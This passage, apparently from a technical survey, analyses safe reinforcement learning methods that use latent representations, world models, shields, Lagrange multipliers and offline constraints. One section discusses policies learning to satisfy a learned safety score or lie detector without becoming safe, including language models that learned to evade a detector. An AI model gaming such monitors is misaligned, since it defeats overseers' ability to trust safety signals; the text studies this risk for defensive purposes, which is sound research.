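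The vector only informs the policy, which can use its distance from danger to pass closer as well as to keep away. This may have happened in the first of the two bad cases, where the success rate rose from 52 to 71 per cent as the cost doubled. It can't explain the second, where the success rate fell.

### Training the latent state to predict violations

Mani and colleagues attach the safety estimate to the policy's input and leave the rest of the input unchanged. An earlier paper, *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), used a safety estimate to shape the latent state itself, with an encoder that has two objectives.

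The dynamics objective trains the encoder so that a small transition model can predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. An encoder could satisfy this by giving every state the same encoding. To discourage that, the program compares each prediction with the output of a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first. The loss measures the cosine similarity between the prediction and that output over the next four steps.

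The feasibility objective asks that a small network be able to predict the following score from the latent state:

F(s, a) = E[ max over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where c is 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise. This is the average of γᴺ, the constraint decay function from the discussion of labels. As γ approaches 1, it becomes the probability that the policy ever commits a violation. Despite the name, the score describes the policy in training and doesn't show whether a state is feasible.

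The usual alternative is to predict the discounted sum of future costs. This is a noisier target because the sum changes whenever the policy changes how long the robot stays in a zone that incurs costs. Suppose a robot is about to enter a zone with a cost of 1 per step, and γ = 0.99. The sum is 4.9 if the robot stays for 5 steps and 18.2 if it stays for 20, but the feasibility score is 1 in both cases.

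Cen and colleagues prove that along any trajectory, the score changes no more from step to step, on average, than the sum does. This is partly because the score never exceeds 1, while the sum can reach 100 at γ = 0.99. The score loses this advantage when the first violation ends the episode, as in the lava grid, because the sum then has only one term and equals the score.

They tested the method on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with sensor readings and three with images. The clearest evidence comes from removing one part at a time on two of the sensor tasks, with a cost limit of 10:

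| Version | Reward, goal task | Reward, button task |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Without the dynamics objective | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| Without the feasibility objective | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Policy receives only the latent state | 5.9 | 7.3 |

The average cost was between 9.4 and 10.2 in every row. The learning algorithm raises its penalty until the cost meets the limit, so a better safety estimate results in more reward at the same cost. The standard deviations are between 2 and 4, so the differences on the button task are uncertain.

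The bottom row shows a risk of replacing the sensor readings with a safety-trained latent state. Cen and colleagues suggest that the latent state loses information the reward depends on, such as the distance to the goal. The full method gives the policy both the sensor readings and the latent state.

The method also earned far more reward within the cost limit than four established algorithms, for example 24.4 against at most 13.4 on an easier goal task. That comparison is weaker evidence for the encoder, because the method uses a different base algorithm, which also outperformed one of the four in other tests. The idea is still in use. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) feeds a learned representation to the networks that estimate reward and cost, and reports higher return and lower cost than with the raw state on three Safety Gym tasks.

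### A reward read from a language model's hidden states

In both methods so far, the penalties come from real violations. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the learned score itself part of the reward. The agent is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such a model may work through harmful material in its reasoning and then refuse the harmful request in its answer. The paper's method, CRAFT, is meant to make the reasoning safe too.

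The latent state is a unit-length vector z. A small network computes it from the model's hidden state, its internal vector of activations, at the last word of the reasoning. Training examples are labelled safe, unsafe, or "rethink", which means the reasoning is not clearly harmful but needs another look. A contrastive loss arranges the latent states around three centres, one for each label, and a scorer learns to turn z into a probability of safety, p_z.

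The model then trains with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

- R_latent = α cos(z, safe centre) − β cos(z, unsafe centre) + γ cos(z, rethink centre)
- R_text = 2p_y − 1
- R_consistency = 1 − |p_z − p_y|

Here p_y is the probability that the final answer is safe, according to an external evaluator, and γ is a weight, not the discount factor.

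Suppose the model refuses a request, so p_y = 0.95, but its hidden state looks unsafe, with p_z = 0.2. The text term is 0.9, close to its maximum, but the consistency term is only 0.25. The consistency term isn't enough on its own, because it takes its maximum value of 1 for a harmful answer with p_z = p_y = 0.1. The text term is needed to penalize that answer, with a value of −0.8.

Luo and colleagues prove that when GRPO reaches a local optimum of the total reward, the average gap between p_z and p_y is at most Cε, where C is a constant and ε is a small distance in the latent space. The proof assumes that the scorer changes smoothly, that the external evaluator stays fixed, and that a slight change to the model can move its latent state by up to ε without changing its outputs. If the gap were larger than Cε, such a change could bring p_z closer to p_y and raise the reward, so the model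 would not be at a local optimum.

The assumption about unchanged outputs weakens the result. In the proof, the model earns a higher reward while writing the same text, including the same reasoning. The theorem therefore shows that the two scores will agree, but the reasoning could be as harmful as before. GRPO also seems unlikely to make a change that leaves the outputs the same. In its standard form, it learns by making some texts more likely than others, so it has nothing to reinforce when all the probabilities stay the same. Finally, the proof doesn't rule out that the change lowers the latent term by as much as it raises the consistency term.

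The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Luo and colleagues trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on two sets of harmful requests, some disguised to get past a model's safeguards. On average across both models and both sets, the measure of harmful reasoning fell by 82 per cent and the measure of harmful answers fell by about 90 per cent. The best of six competing methods did somewhat worse. Average accuracy in mathematics and programming rose by 8 per cent, so the models did not become safer by becoming less capable.

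All parts of the reward contributed. Training with the full reward lowered the smaller model's combined harm score from 0.52 to 0.10. The score after training was 0.37 without the consistency term, 0.35 without the latent term, and 0.28 without the text term.

### Satisfying the score without being safe

A policy rewarded by a learned safety score can increase its reward by behaving more safely or by finding behaviour that the score wrongly rates as safe. The second is a risk with any learned score, because all of them make some errors and reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that gets the most reward.

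The risk that a policy learns to improve its safety estimate without acting more safely depends on where the estimate enters training. In Mani and colleagues' method, the policy gains nothing by making the vector look safer, because its penalties come from real violations. The same is largely true of Cen and colleagues' method. CRAFT is much more exposed to this risk because two of its three reward terms depend on a score computed from the hidden states of the model being trained.

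Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a learned lie detector to help label training data for language models. Some of the resulting models were honest, and others learned to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector was accurate, when the model explored less during training, and when a penalty kept the model close to the original.

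One precaution is to read the score from a network other than the one being trained. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to correct its own false claims, using a reward computed from the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its score only by writing different text. A separate grader with web search found 10 per cent fewer false claims in the trained model's ordinary answers. The model made as many claims as before, so it had not simply become vague. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the score, but accept that this could change with more training.

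CRAFT doesn't take this precaution, so the evidence for it depends on outside judges. The main measure of harm in the answers is weak evidence because the same scoring method supplied the text reward. GPT-4o, which had no part in the reward, judged the reasoning. Luo and colleagues also repeated one of the tests with another classifier, Llama Guard, and CRAFT again had the lowest average harm scores. They call this classifier independent of the training reward, but they also used it to validate the labels behind the latent space, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the main measure.

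These checks make it unlikely that the models learned only to improve their scores. They don't show how reliable the score would be under more training or deliberate attack, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested attacks aimed at the latent score.

A more direct test is to measure the score's errors again on what the trained policy produces. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a safety score read from an image generator's latent states. After reinforcement learning, the score's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.94, and the share of unsafe cases it missed rose from 4 to 6 per cent. The same test for CRAFT would collect the model's reasoning at several points during training and measure how often p_z is high when an outside judge finds the text harmful. If that share rose as the reward rose, the model would be learning to get a high p_z for harmful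 reasoning.

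## Training and planning inside a learned model of the environment

In most of the methods so far, the agent learns what to avoid from real violations. A world model also has to learn from some real violations, but the agent can then practise on thousands of simulated ones.

### Training the model

A world model makes two estimates of each latent state. It predicts one from the previous latent state and the action, and computes the other with the new image as well. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, add safety labels to the world model of Dreamer, an earlier version of DreamerV3. Their loss for each step is

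L = image error + reward error + label error + KL( estimate with the image ‖ prediction without it )

A decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, and small networks predict the reward and the safety label. The KL term draws the two estimates of the latent state together, so the model learns to predict latent states without seeing the images. After training, it can run without images. Given a latent state and an action, it predicts the next latent state, the reward, and the safety label. Repeating this step with new actions produces an imagined rollout.

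An ordinary VAE left out the small white lava patch because recording its position added 6.9 to the loss, while omitting it added only 4. With the new KL term, recording the position can give the lower loss, because a world model is penalized only for information it could not have predicted from the previous latent state. If the patch stays still, recording its position adds 6.9 in the first frame and almost nothing afterwards, but omitting it adds 4 in every frame. He and colleagues train on sequences of 50 grid images, over which the omission would add about 200.

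Minimising the label error favours recording the patch, whatever its size. Suppose the agent is in lava in 5 per cent of frames and the episode continues after a violation. A model that doesn't record where the lava is can do no better than predict a 5 per cent risk each time. With cross-entropy, this adds a loss of about 0.2 per frame, or 10 over 50 frames. That is more than 6.9, so recording the position would reduce the total loss even if the patch were too faint to affect the image error. The model also has to record the position early, because the next label depends on where the agent is now in relation to the lava.

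This incentive weakens as violations become rarer. If the agent is in lava in one frame out of 1,000, ignoring the lava adds only 0.4 to the loss over 50 frames. The incentive also depends on the type of loss. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a squared error for the label, so ignoring the lava would add 2.4 instead of 10 in the 5 per cent example. The loss used by He and colleagues counts violations three times as heavily as safe steps, which strengthens the incentive.

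### Imagined steps in place of real ones

In the grid experiments of He and colleagues, the program runs 100 training updates after every 500-step episode. In each update, the learned model simulates 15 steps from every frame in 50 sequences of 50 frames. That is 3.75 million simulated steps per episode, or 7,500 for each real step.

One experiment compared Dreamer, without any safety filter, with CPO, which learns only from real steps. On a fixed grid, Dreamer committed 2,306 violations during training and CPO committed 16,455. CPO trained for twice as many steps, so its rate per step was about 3.6 times as high. On grids with a new layout in every episode, however, Dreamer committed 15,309 violations and CPO 18,705, so Dreamer had the higher rate per step, probably because its model predicted unfamiliar layouts less well. Training in a learned model can reduce real violations only if the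 model is accurate enough for the learned behavior to work in the real environment.

### Searching for a safe plan

An agent can use a world model without training a policy, by searching for a good sequence of actions at each step. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does this with separately trained parts. It trains a VAE on recorded images and then freezes it, so the encoder never learns from safety labels. The VAE's KL weight is one millionth, which removes nearly all of the penalty for encoding small objects. LS3 then uses the latent states to train a dynamics model, a classifier for violations and a classifier for the "safe set", the states from which the agent had gone on to complete its task.

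If the agent has reached the goal from a state before, it can probably do so again without a violation. The safe set is therefore a cautious estimate of the feasible set. A failed attempt may also have passed through good states, so Wilcox and colleagues train the safe-set classifier f on the target

max{ 1 if the state was part of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, γ f(next state) }

With γ = 0.9, a state from a failed attempt gets a target of 0.81 if the next state scores 0.9.

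At each step, the planner samples at least 1,000 action sequences, each three to five steps long, and simulates each one 20 times. It uses the best tenth to generate new sequences and does this for five rounds. The chance of a violation must stay below 20 per cent at every step of a plan, and the last state must be in the safe set. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, and the planner starts again. If no plan ends in the safe set, the planner lowers the threshold for membership in that set by a fifth and repeats the search.

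The condition on the last state lets a short plan account for a collision that would happen after the plan ends. Suppose the braking car is 12 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the plan has three steps of 0.1 seconds. If the car coasts for all three steps, it hasn't collided yet, but it is 9 m from the obstacle and needs 10 m to stop. No successful drive has passed through that state, so an accurate classifier would reject the plan and the car would brake.

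The table compares the planner with a version without the safe set, and with a policy that starts from demonstrations and receives a penalty for violations. All figures are percentages averaged over training.

| Task | LS3: success | LS3: violations | No safe set: success | No safe set: violations | Policy: success | Policy: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8 | 0.5 | 81.8 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
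| Reaching | 87.0 | 10.2 | 73.6 | 24.7 | 50.2 | 14.6 |
| Pushing blocks | 64.8 | 10.7 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 42.5 | 3.3 |

The safe set raised success on all three tasks and more than halved violations on two. On the pushing task, its effect on violations was within the margin of error. The policy had fewer violations on that task. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to the policy completing the task less often and therefore spending less time near dangerous states. The planner needed 50 to 500 successful demonstrations, along with recordings of violations or random movements.

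Latent shielding, a method by He and colleagues, combines planning with a trained policy. The policy proposes an action, and the world model simulates up to 20 futures that start with it and continue with the policy's own choices plus some noise. If the share of futures with a predicted violation exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions, and if none passes, it picks one at random. The agent also receives a negative reward whenever the shield intervenes, so the policy gradually learns to propose safer actions.

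A shield based on an untrained model might reject every action, and the agent would never collect the data needed to correct the model. On the grids, He and colleagues therefore left the shield off for the first 10 episodes, used it in every third episode until episode 20, in every second episode until episode 30, and in every episode after that. On the fixed grid, the agent earned more reward over the first 100 episodes with this schedule than with shielding from the start.

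Latent shielding was tested on the grids and on a task where a car must stop as close as possible to a cliff edge. The car's controls sometimes stick, so it repeats its previous action. The table includes an earlier shield that looks ahead in the real simulator instead of a learned model.

| Environment | Training violations: no shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield | Test violations per episode: no shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield |
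|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Changing grid | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The latent shield cut test violations by about 87 per cent on both grids. It had a smaller effect during training, when it prevented only 8 per cent of violations on the changing grid. The simulator shield prevented all violations on both grids, so the remaining violations came from errors in the learned model and from the episodes without a shield.

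### The Lagrange multiplier

Without a planner or a shield, a policy has to learn the balance between reward and cost in training, usually through the adjustable penalty λ introduced earlier. The rule for adjusting λ follows from the Lagrangian, which combines the policy's expected reward R(π), its expected cost C(π) and the limit d into one function:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ( C(π) − d ),  with λ ≥ 0

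The multiplier λ sets how heavily L penalizes cost. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the cost is above the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the cost is below the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which makes L equal to R(π). The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward within the limit.

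Training approximates this contest by changing the policy and λ in turn. With λ fixed, λd is a constant, so the policy maximizes R − λC. With the policy fixed, the slope of L with respect to λ is d − C(π). A step downhill of size α gives

λ ← max{ 0, λ + α( C(π) − d ) }

Safe SLAC, which Hogewind and colleagues introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, applies this rule to a policy that acts on latent states. It trains its latent model on images, rewards and safety labels, much as latent shielding does. But it does not use imagined rollouts, so its safety critic learns only from recorded experience.

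The critic's estimate would be a convenient value for C(π) in the update of λ, but its bias kept the policy from becoming safe. For example, if the critic reports half the true cost and the limit is 25, λ stops rising while the true cost is still 50. Hogewind and colleagues therefore used the actual cost of each training episode. (The loss printed for λ would lower it after any episode with a cost, but the text describes the rule above.)

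Safe SLAC kept its average cost within the limit of 25 per episode on five of six Safety Gym tasks with camera images. It slightly exceeded the limit on the sixth, where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal. Tripling the step size for λ made that robot much safer but reduced its reward. Each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost, so a limit of 25 still permits many violations.

Safe SLAC does not train on imagined rollouts, so it can need more experience. On one navigation task, it needed about 40 per cent more to match LAMBDA, which trains on rollouts from several sampled world models. On another, Safe SLAC trained for a million steps in 10 hours and 14 minutes, while LAMBDA took 13 hours and 20 minutes. LAMBDA's longer computation could still be preferable on a real robot, because gathering more experience means more safety violations.

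### A barrier in the latent space

A limit on total cost does not tell the policy which moments are dangerous. Zhan and colleagues instead learn a barrier function B, which gives every latent state a number. The function should satisfy three conditions:

- B(z) > 0 if z is safe
- B(z) < 0 if z is unsafe
- B(z′) − B(z) + αB(z′) > 0, where z′ is the expected next latent state under the policy

If α is a positive constant, the last condition means that B(z′) > B(z)/(1 + α). With α = 0.25, a state with B = 1 must be followed by one with B above 0.8, and then by one with B above 0.64. A positive B can approach zero but never cross it, so an agent that starts in the safe region stays there. From a state with B = −1, the next state must have B above −0.8, which moves the agent back towards safety.

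The loss adds up how far each condition is from holding, with a small margin, over imagined rollouts labeled by the world model's safety predictions. Since z′ depends on the action, minimizing the loss adjusts both B and the policy. Zhan and colleagues report fewer violations during training on Safety Gym than with existing methods, and competitive reward.

The conditions conflict when the labels mark only current violations. The braking car 8 m from the obstacle has not crashed, so B must be positive there. B must be negative in the crash 12 steps later, but the last condition does not allow it to cross zero in between. No function can satisfy all three conditions, so training produces a compromise that may misplace the boundary. Labelling every infeasible state as unsafe would remove the conflict in this state, but the designer would then need the hazard value or something like it. Even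 without the conflict, the barrier offers no formal guarantee, because the last condition covers only the expected next state and the camera may not show everything.

### Planning with calibrated errors

If a model's predictions are slightly wrong, a plan that passes just beside a hazard can end inside it. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this with SLS², a planner that keeps a margin from hazards based on measured prediction errors.

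Its world model has no decoder and predicts neither reward nor safety labels. The main loss is the squared distance between predicted and actual latent states, averaged over five steps of a rollout in which each prediction feeds into the next. Another term keeps the latent states spread out so that they can't all collapse onto one point. For the constrained tasks, the encoder reduces an image to 5 or 12 numbers, and the latent state also includes their rate of change. On a task without a safety constraint, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, the success rate was 83.5 per cent with training over several steps and 24.5 per cent with training on single steps.

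Nath and colleagues freeze a trained encoder, label simulator images as allowed or forbidden, and train a small safety constraint checker on the latent states. On one task, the checker is a linear function. They set the checker's threshold by conformal calibration on held-out forbidden images.

They calibrate the prediction errors in the same way. For each recorded transition, e is the difference between the actual and predicted next latent state, and the score is

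r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

where Σ describes the usual size and direction of the errors. For a plan of T steps with a permitted failure rate δ, they choose a threshold q that a new score exceeds with probability at most δ/T. The chance that any of the T errors exceeds q is then at most δ. With T = 10 and δ = 0.1, each step may fail one time in a hundred.

The planner calculates how errors up to this size could build up, after accounting for the controller's corrections. This gives a tube around the planned path, and the planner looks for a path whose entire tube stays within the constraint. The table shows the share of simulated trials without a violation, with about 35 trials per entry.

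| Task | SLS² | Constraint checker without error bounds | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, with forbidden joint angles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Moving a cube, with a height limit | 94.3% | 30.6% | 0% |
| Moving a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69.4% | 54.3% |

The error bounds clearly helped on the cube and rope tasks, though two of the 35 cube trials still broke the height limit. Even a result of no violations in 35 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

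The formal guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. It covers only the five or ten steps of a single plan. For the rope task, Nath and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 0.4, so the guaranteed probability is at most 60 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that errors during use resemble those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues describe these data as held out in the main text, but write in the appendix that they come from the same expert rollouts used to train the models. If the model was trained on those transitions, its errors on them would be unusually small and the tubes would be too narrow. A test on real robot arms used the planner without safety constraints.

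### Training a robot policy in imagined video

*SafeDojo* (June 2026) applies the Lagrange multiplier to a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot arm movements. The world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters. For each group of four tasks, the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with a collision. They then trained a separate safety network on the generator's latent states. This network takes the current latent state and the next eight movements and predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.

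The cost of an imagined trajectory is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, because a brief collision would barely raise the average over the whole trajectory. If the probability is 0.9 for 16 of 240 steps and zero for the rest, the overall average is 0.06, below the limit of 0.2, while the average of the highest 16 is 0.9.

The policy trains with GRPO on groups of 16 imagined attempts. Within each group, the program rescales rewards and costs separately to the same spread, then subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The rescaling discards the absolute size of the costs, which can then affect the penalties only through λ. For a given λ, costs between 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same penalties as costs between 0.1 and 0.2.

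With a step size of 0.05, an average cost of 0.4 raises λ by only 0.01 per update. Training lasts 20 to 100 updates, so results depend heavily on the starting value of λ. On one task, the robot succeeded without a collision in 58 per cent of episodes when λ started at 0.2, 38 per cent when it started at 0.1, and 26 per cent when it started at 0.6.

Across 16 simulated tasks, the robot trained with SafeDojo completed 53.25 per cent of episodes without a collision. The best competing method, SafeVLA, which also trains under a cost constraint but has no world model, reached 45 per cent. Most of this gain came from completing more tasks rather than from avoiding collisions. Averaging the published results for each task gives a collision rate of 27 per cent for SafeDojo, 29 per cent for SafeVLA and 36 per cent for the policy that both started from. With the obstacles in new positions, both methods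 completed about 49.5 per cent of episodes safely, and SafeDojo collided slightly more often than SafeVLA.

SafeDojo used 750 trajectories with collisions for each group of tasks, while a single SafeVLA policy used 4,282. On real robot arms, SafeDojo completed 70 per cent of 50 trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 36 per cent for SafeVLA. SafeDojo used no recordings of real collisions.

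On the task used to test the starting value of λ, the final cost predicted inside the learned model was 0.10, half the limit, but the robot collided in 28 per cent of simulator episodes. The predicted cost is not a collision rate, and the paper acknowledges that it does not show whether the policy meets the original constraint.

### Choosing a design

A safety classifier added after the world model is trained is easy to change. Nath and colleagues, for example, could impose a height limit on a model that had been trained without one. But all three of their constraints concerned the position of the robot or the object it was moving, which the model needs for its predictions anyway. Leaving out an obstacle that never moves and that nothing touches does little harm to the prediction of latent states, so a latent state of 5 or 12 numbers could easily omit it, like the block that Mootz and colleagues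 found missing. This is less likely in SafeDojo, whose safety network receives 24,576 numbers from the video model.

If the designer knows the hazards in advance and the latent state is small, including the label in the model's loss seems the safer choice. The evidence is indirect, because neither He and colleagues nor Hogewind and colleagues isolated the effect of the label error.

A planner checks every plan against the constraint, and the designer can change the constraint without retraining a policy. However, planning requires computation at every step. With three-step plans, LS3 predicts 300,000 latent states to choose one action. SLS² takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, whereas the steps in its cube and rope recordings are 0.05 seconds apart. SafeDojo needed 32 graphics processors to train its policy, which then runs without the world model but also without any check on individual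 actions. Latent shielding is a compromise in which the policy proposes each action and the world model is used only to check it.

Longer rollouts accumulate more error because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model keeps an obstacle in the right place with probability 0.99 at each step, the chance that the obstacle is still there is 92 per cent after 8 steps but only 9 per cent after 240. Wilcox and colleagues found that three-step plans worked best on the pushing task. Longer plans failed because of model errors, and one-step plans kept the robot too close to what it had already done.

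SafeDojo's rollouts last up to 240 steps on most tasks and 512 on the longest. SafeDojo sometimes trains its video model on clips with frozen opening frames to make the model more tolerant of its own mistakes. Adding the predicted states for the next eight steps to the safety network's input raised safe success on one task only from 48 to 50 per cent, and using those predictions alone lowered it to 36 per cent.

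A planner that uses short rollouts therefore needs a way to estimate what happens after they end. LS3 uses its safe set for this, and a safety critic or hazard value could do the same. Latent shielding has no such estimate and simulates only two steps ahead on the grids, which would be too few for the braking car.

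## Learning a safe policy from a fixed dataset

Most of the agents described so far could try an action and learn from the result. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains only on a dataset recorded in advance, such as logs from human drivers or earlier controllers. Training therefore causes no violations, but the agent also can't test a doubtful action, so nothing corrects a wrong estimate.

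A critic, a network that estimates the future reward or cost of an action, is most likely to be wrong about actions that are missing from the data. It may rate such an action far too highly, and a policy trained to maximise the rating will then choose it. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but this is not enough for safety because some of that behaviour is unsafe. Koirala and colleagues plotted the trajectories in several datasets from DSRL, a standard benchmark for this problem, and found that unsafe trajectories often outnumbered safe ones.

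### Safe choices instead of safe places

The methods in this section use a conditional VAE, usually to encode actions. The encoder takes a recorded state s and action a and outputs a distribution over a latent vector z. The decoder takes z and s and reconstructs a. After training, the policy needs only the decoder. The policy picks a z, for example by sampling from the standard normal prior, and the decoder turns z and the current state into an action.

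In a state encoder's latent space, an unsafe region contains dangerous states, but here z represents a choice, and the action it decodes to depends on the state. For example, z = 0 might decode to a left turn when the agent faces lava and to a step forward on open floor. The designer tries to make values of z near zero, where the prior is densest, decode to low-cost actions.

The agent can therefore be unsafe even when z is near zero. When the braking car is 8 m from the obstacle, z = 0 decodes to some action, perhaps full braking, but the car still crashes.

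### Weighting each action by its cost

Koirala and colleagues call their method Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints (LSPC). Its loss follows from a trade-off between low cost and staying close to the data. Let Qᶜ(s, a) be the estimated future cost of action a in state s, and let π_b be the mix of policies that produced the data. For each state, the aim is to find the policy π that minimises

E[ Qᶜ(s, a) ] + (1/λ) · KL( π ‖ π_b )

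The solution is the recorded distribution of actions, reweighted by cost:

π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) · exp( −λ Qᶜ(s, a) )

Advantage-weighted regression fits a policy to this distribution by imitating the recorded actions, with an exponential weight on each. The weight in LSPC is

w(s, a) = exp( λ( Vᶜ(s) − Qᶜ(s, a) ) )

where Vᶜ(s) is a typical future cost from state s. An ordinary policy network would maximise the average of w · log π(a | s). A conditional VAE has no simple formula for log π(a | s), but its usual loss is a stand-in for −log π(a | s), so the weight multiplies that loss instead:

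L(s, a) = w(s, a) · [ ‖a − â‖² + β · KL( q(z | s, a) ‖ N(0, 1) ) ]

Here â is the reconstructed action, q is the encoder's distribution and β is 0.5. The squared error stands for the decoder's log-likelihood.

Suppose the car is 10.5 m from the obstacle, and half the recorded drivers brake while the other half coast. Braking has an expected future cost of 0 and coasting has one of 2. The loss for Vᶜ penalises overestimates more than underestimates, so Vᶜ settles at 0.6 instead of the average of 1. With λ = 2, as in the experiments, the weights are

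- braking: exp(2 × 0.6) = 3.3
- coasting: exp(2 × (0.6 − 2)) = 0.06

Braking counts about 55 times as much as coasting, so it makes up 98 per cent of the fitted policy. But if 99 out of 100 recorded drivers coasted, coasting would still make up 64 per cent. The weights make costly actions less likely, but a bad action that is common in the data can remain the most likely one. On the driving tasks, Koirala and colleagues also gave zero weight to transitions with a cost value above 0.02, which removes them however common they are.

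The uneven loss for Vᶜ is meant to protect against underestimating cost, but as printed it does the opposite, pulling Vᶜ towards the lower-cost actions. This doesn't affect the comparison between braking and coasting, because Vᶜ cancels out, but it does lower the cost estimates for earlier states. Taking the higher of two cost estimates pushes them up instead.

### Restricting z and searching for reward

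The latent vector has 32 numbers. The cautious version of the policy samples each one from the prior but keeps it between −0.25 and 0.25. The prior's density is high in this region, but its total probability is low, although Koirala and colleagues call it a high-probability region. A standard normal number falls in this range 20 per cent of the time, so all 32 do so about 3 times in 10²³. If the encoder uses only two of the numbers to describe an action, the relevant probability is 4 per cent. Either way, the policy works in a small central part of the space, where the decoder may have been trained on few examples.

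The cautious policy ignores reward. A second encoder, which receives only the state, learns to pick a z that earns more. Its output passes through a function that keeps every number between −ε and ε, and the decoder stays frozen while it trains. Its loss is again advantage-weighted regression, this time with weights that favour high-reward actions:

L = −exp( ζ( Qʳ(s, a) − Vʳ(s) ) ) · log p(a | s, z)

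Here Qʳ and Vʳ are the reward counterparts of Qᶜ and Vᶜ, ζ is 2, and p is the decoder's distribution over actions. The second encoder is therefore trained to output the z that best reproduces the rewarding actions in the data. It can't reproduce a dangerous action, even one with a high reward, if no z in the allowed range decodes to that action. The limit ε is 0.25 on most tasks and 0.6 on most of the Bullet Safety Gym tasks.

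The order of the two objectives matters. In one test, Koirala and colleagues trained the conditional VAE for reward and the second encoder for low cost. With a small ε, the second encoder could hardly reduce the cost. A larger ε allowed lower costs but also reduced reward.

The table shows average results on 28 DSRL tasks from three simulators. Each cell gives reward, then cost. A reward of 0 matches the lowest return in the benchmark's records, and 1 matches the highest. A cost of 1 equals the limit. CDT is a sequence model that receives a target reward and a target cost. FISOR combines the hazard value with a diffusion model that generates actions.

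| Method | MetaDrive (driving) | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating safe trajectories only | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| CDT | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 1.04 |
| FISOR | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.03 |
| LSPC, cautious | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.04 |
| LSPC, reward-seeking | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.54 / 0.20 |

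The reward-seeking policy stayed within the limit on all 28 tasks, while CDT exceeded it on ten. Its advantage in reward was largest in driving, where it earned twice as much as FISOR. Oddly, the cautious policy exceeded the limit on one task, a walking robot with a speed limit. Its cost was 1.28, compared with 0.02 for the reward-seeking policy, so choosing at random from the restricted region was not safe on that task.

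More often, seeking reward raises the cost. With λ = 1 instead of 2, the cautious policy stayed safe on two tasks and earned more reward, but the reward-seeking policy built on the same decoder had a higher cost and became potentially unsafe. Koirala and colleagues suggest that the second encoder exploits errors in the decoder. They have no theory linking ε to cost, so the designer has to choose ε by testing.

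### What the bounds require

Koirala and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the policy's expected cost can exceed the limit:

excess cost ≤ [ 2C / (1 − γ)² ] · ( √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2) )

C is the highest possible cost of one step. The derivation assumes that the KL divergence from the learned policy to the cautious one is at most ε₁, and that the divergence from the cautious policy to the best policy within the limit is at most ε₂. Replacing C with the highest reward of one step turns the formula into a bound on the lost reward.

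With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and C = 1, the factor in front is 20,000. If both divergences are as small as 0.01, the bound is about 2,800. The discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the divergences are around 0.00001 or less. The assumption about ε₂ is also strong, because the divergence is infinite if the cautious policy sometimes takes an action that the best policy never takes.

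According to a further theorem, the excess cost shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided the data include some safe examples. The proof has two gaps, so the case for LSPC rests on its experiments. First, the proof assumes that an error multiplied by √N shrinks to zero, where N is the size of the dataset. But this quantity approaches a normal distribution with a fixed spread, according to the theorem the proof relies on. Second, the proof replaces the states the best policy visits with the states in the data. If the best policy spends half its time in states that make up 1 per cent of the data, errors there matter fifty times as much as the proof allows.

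### Generating dangerous examples for the critics

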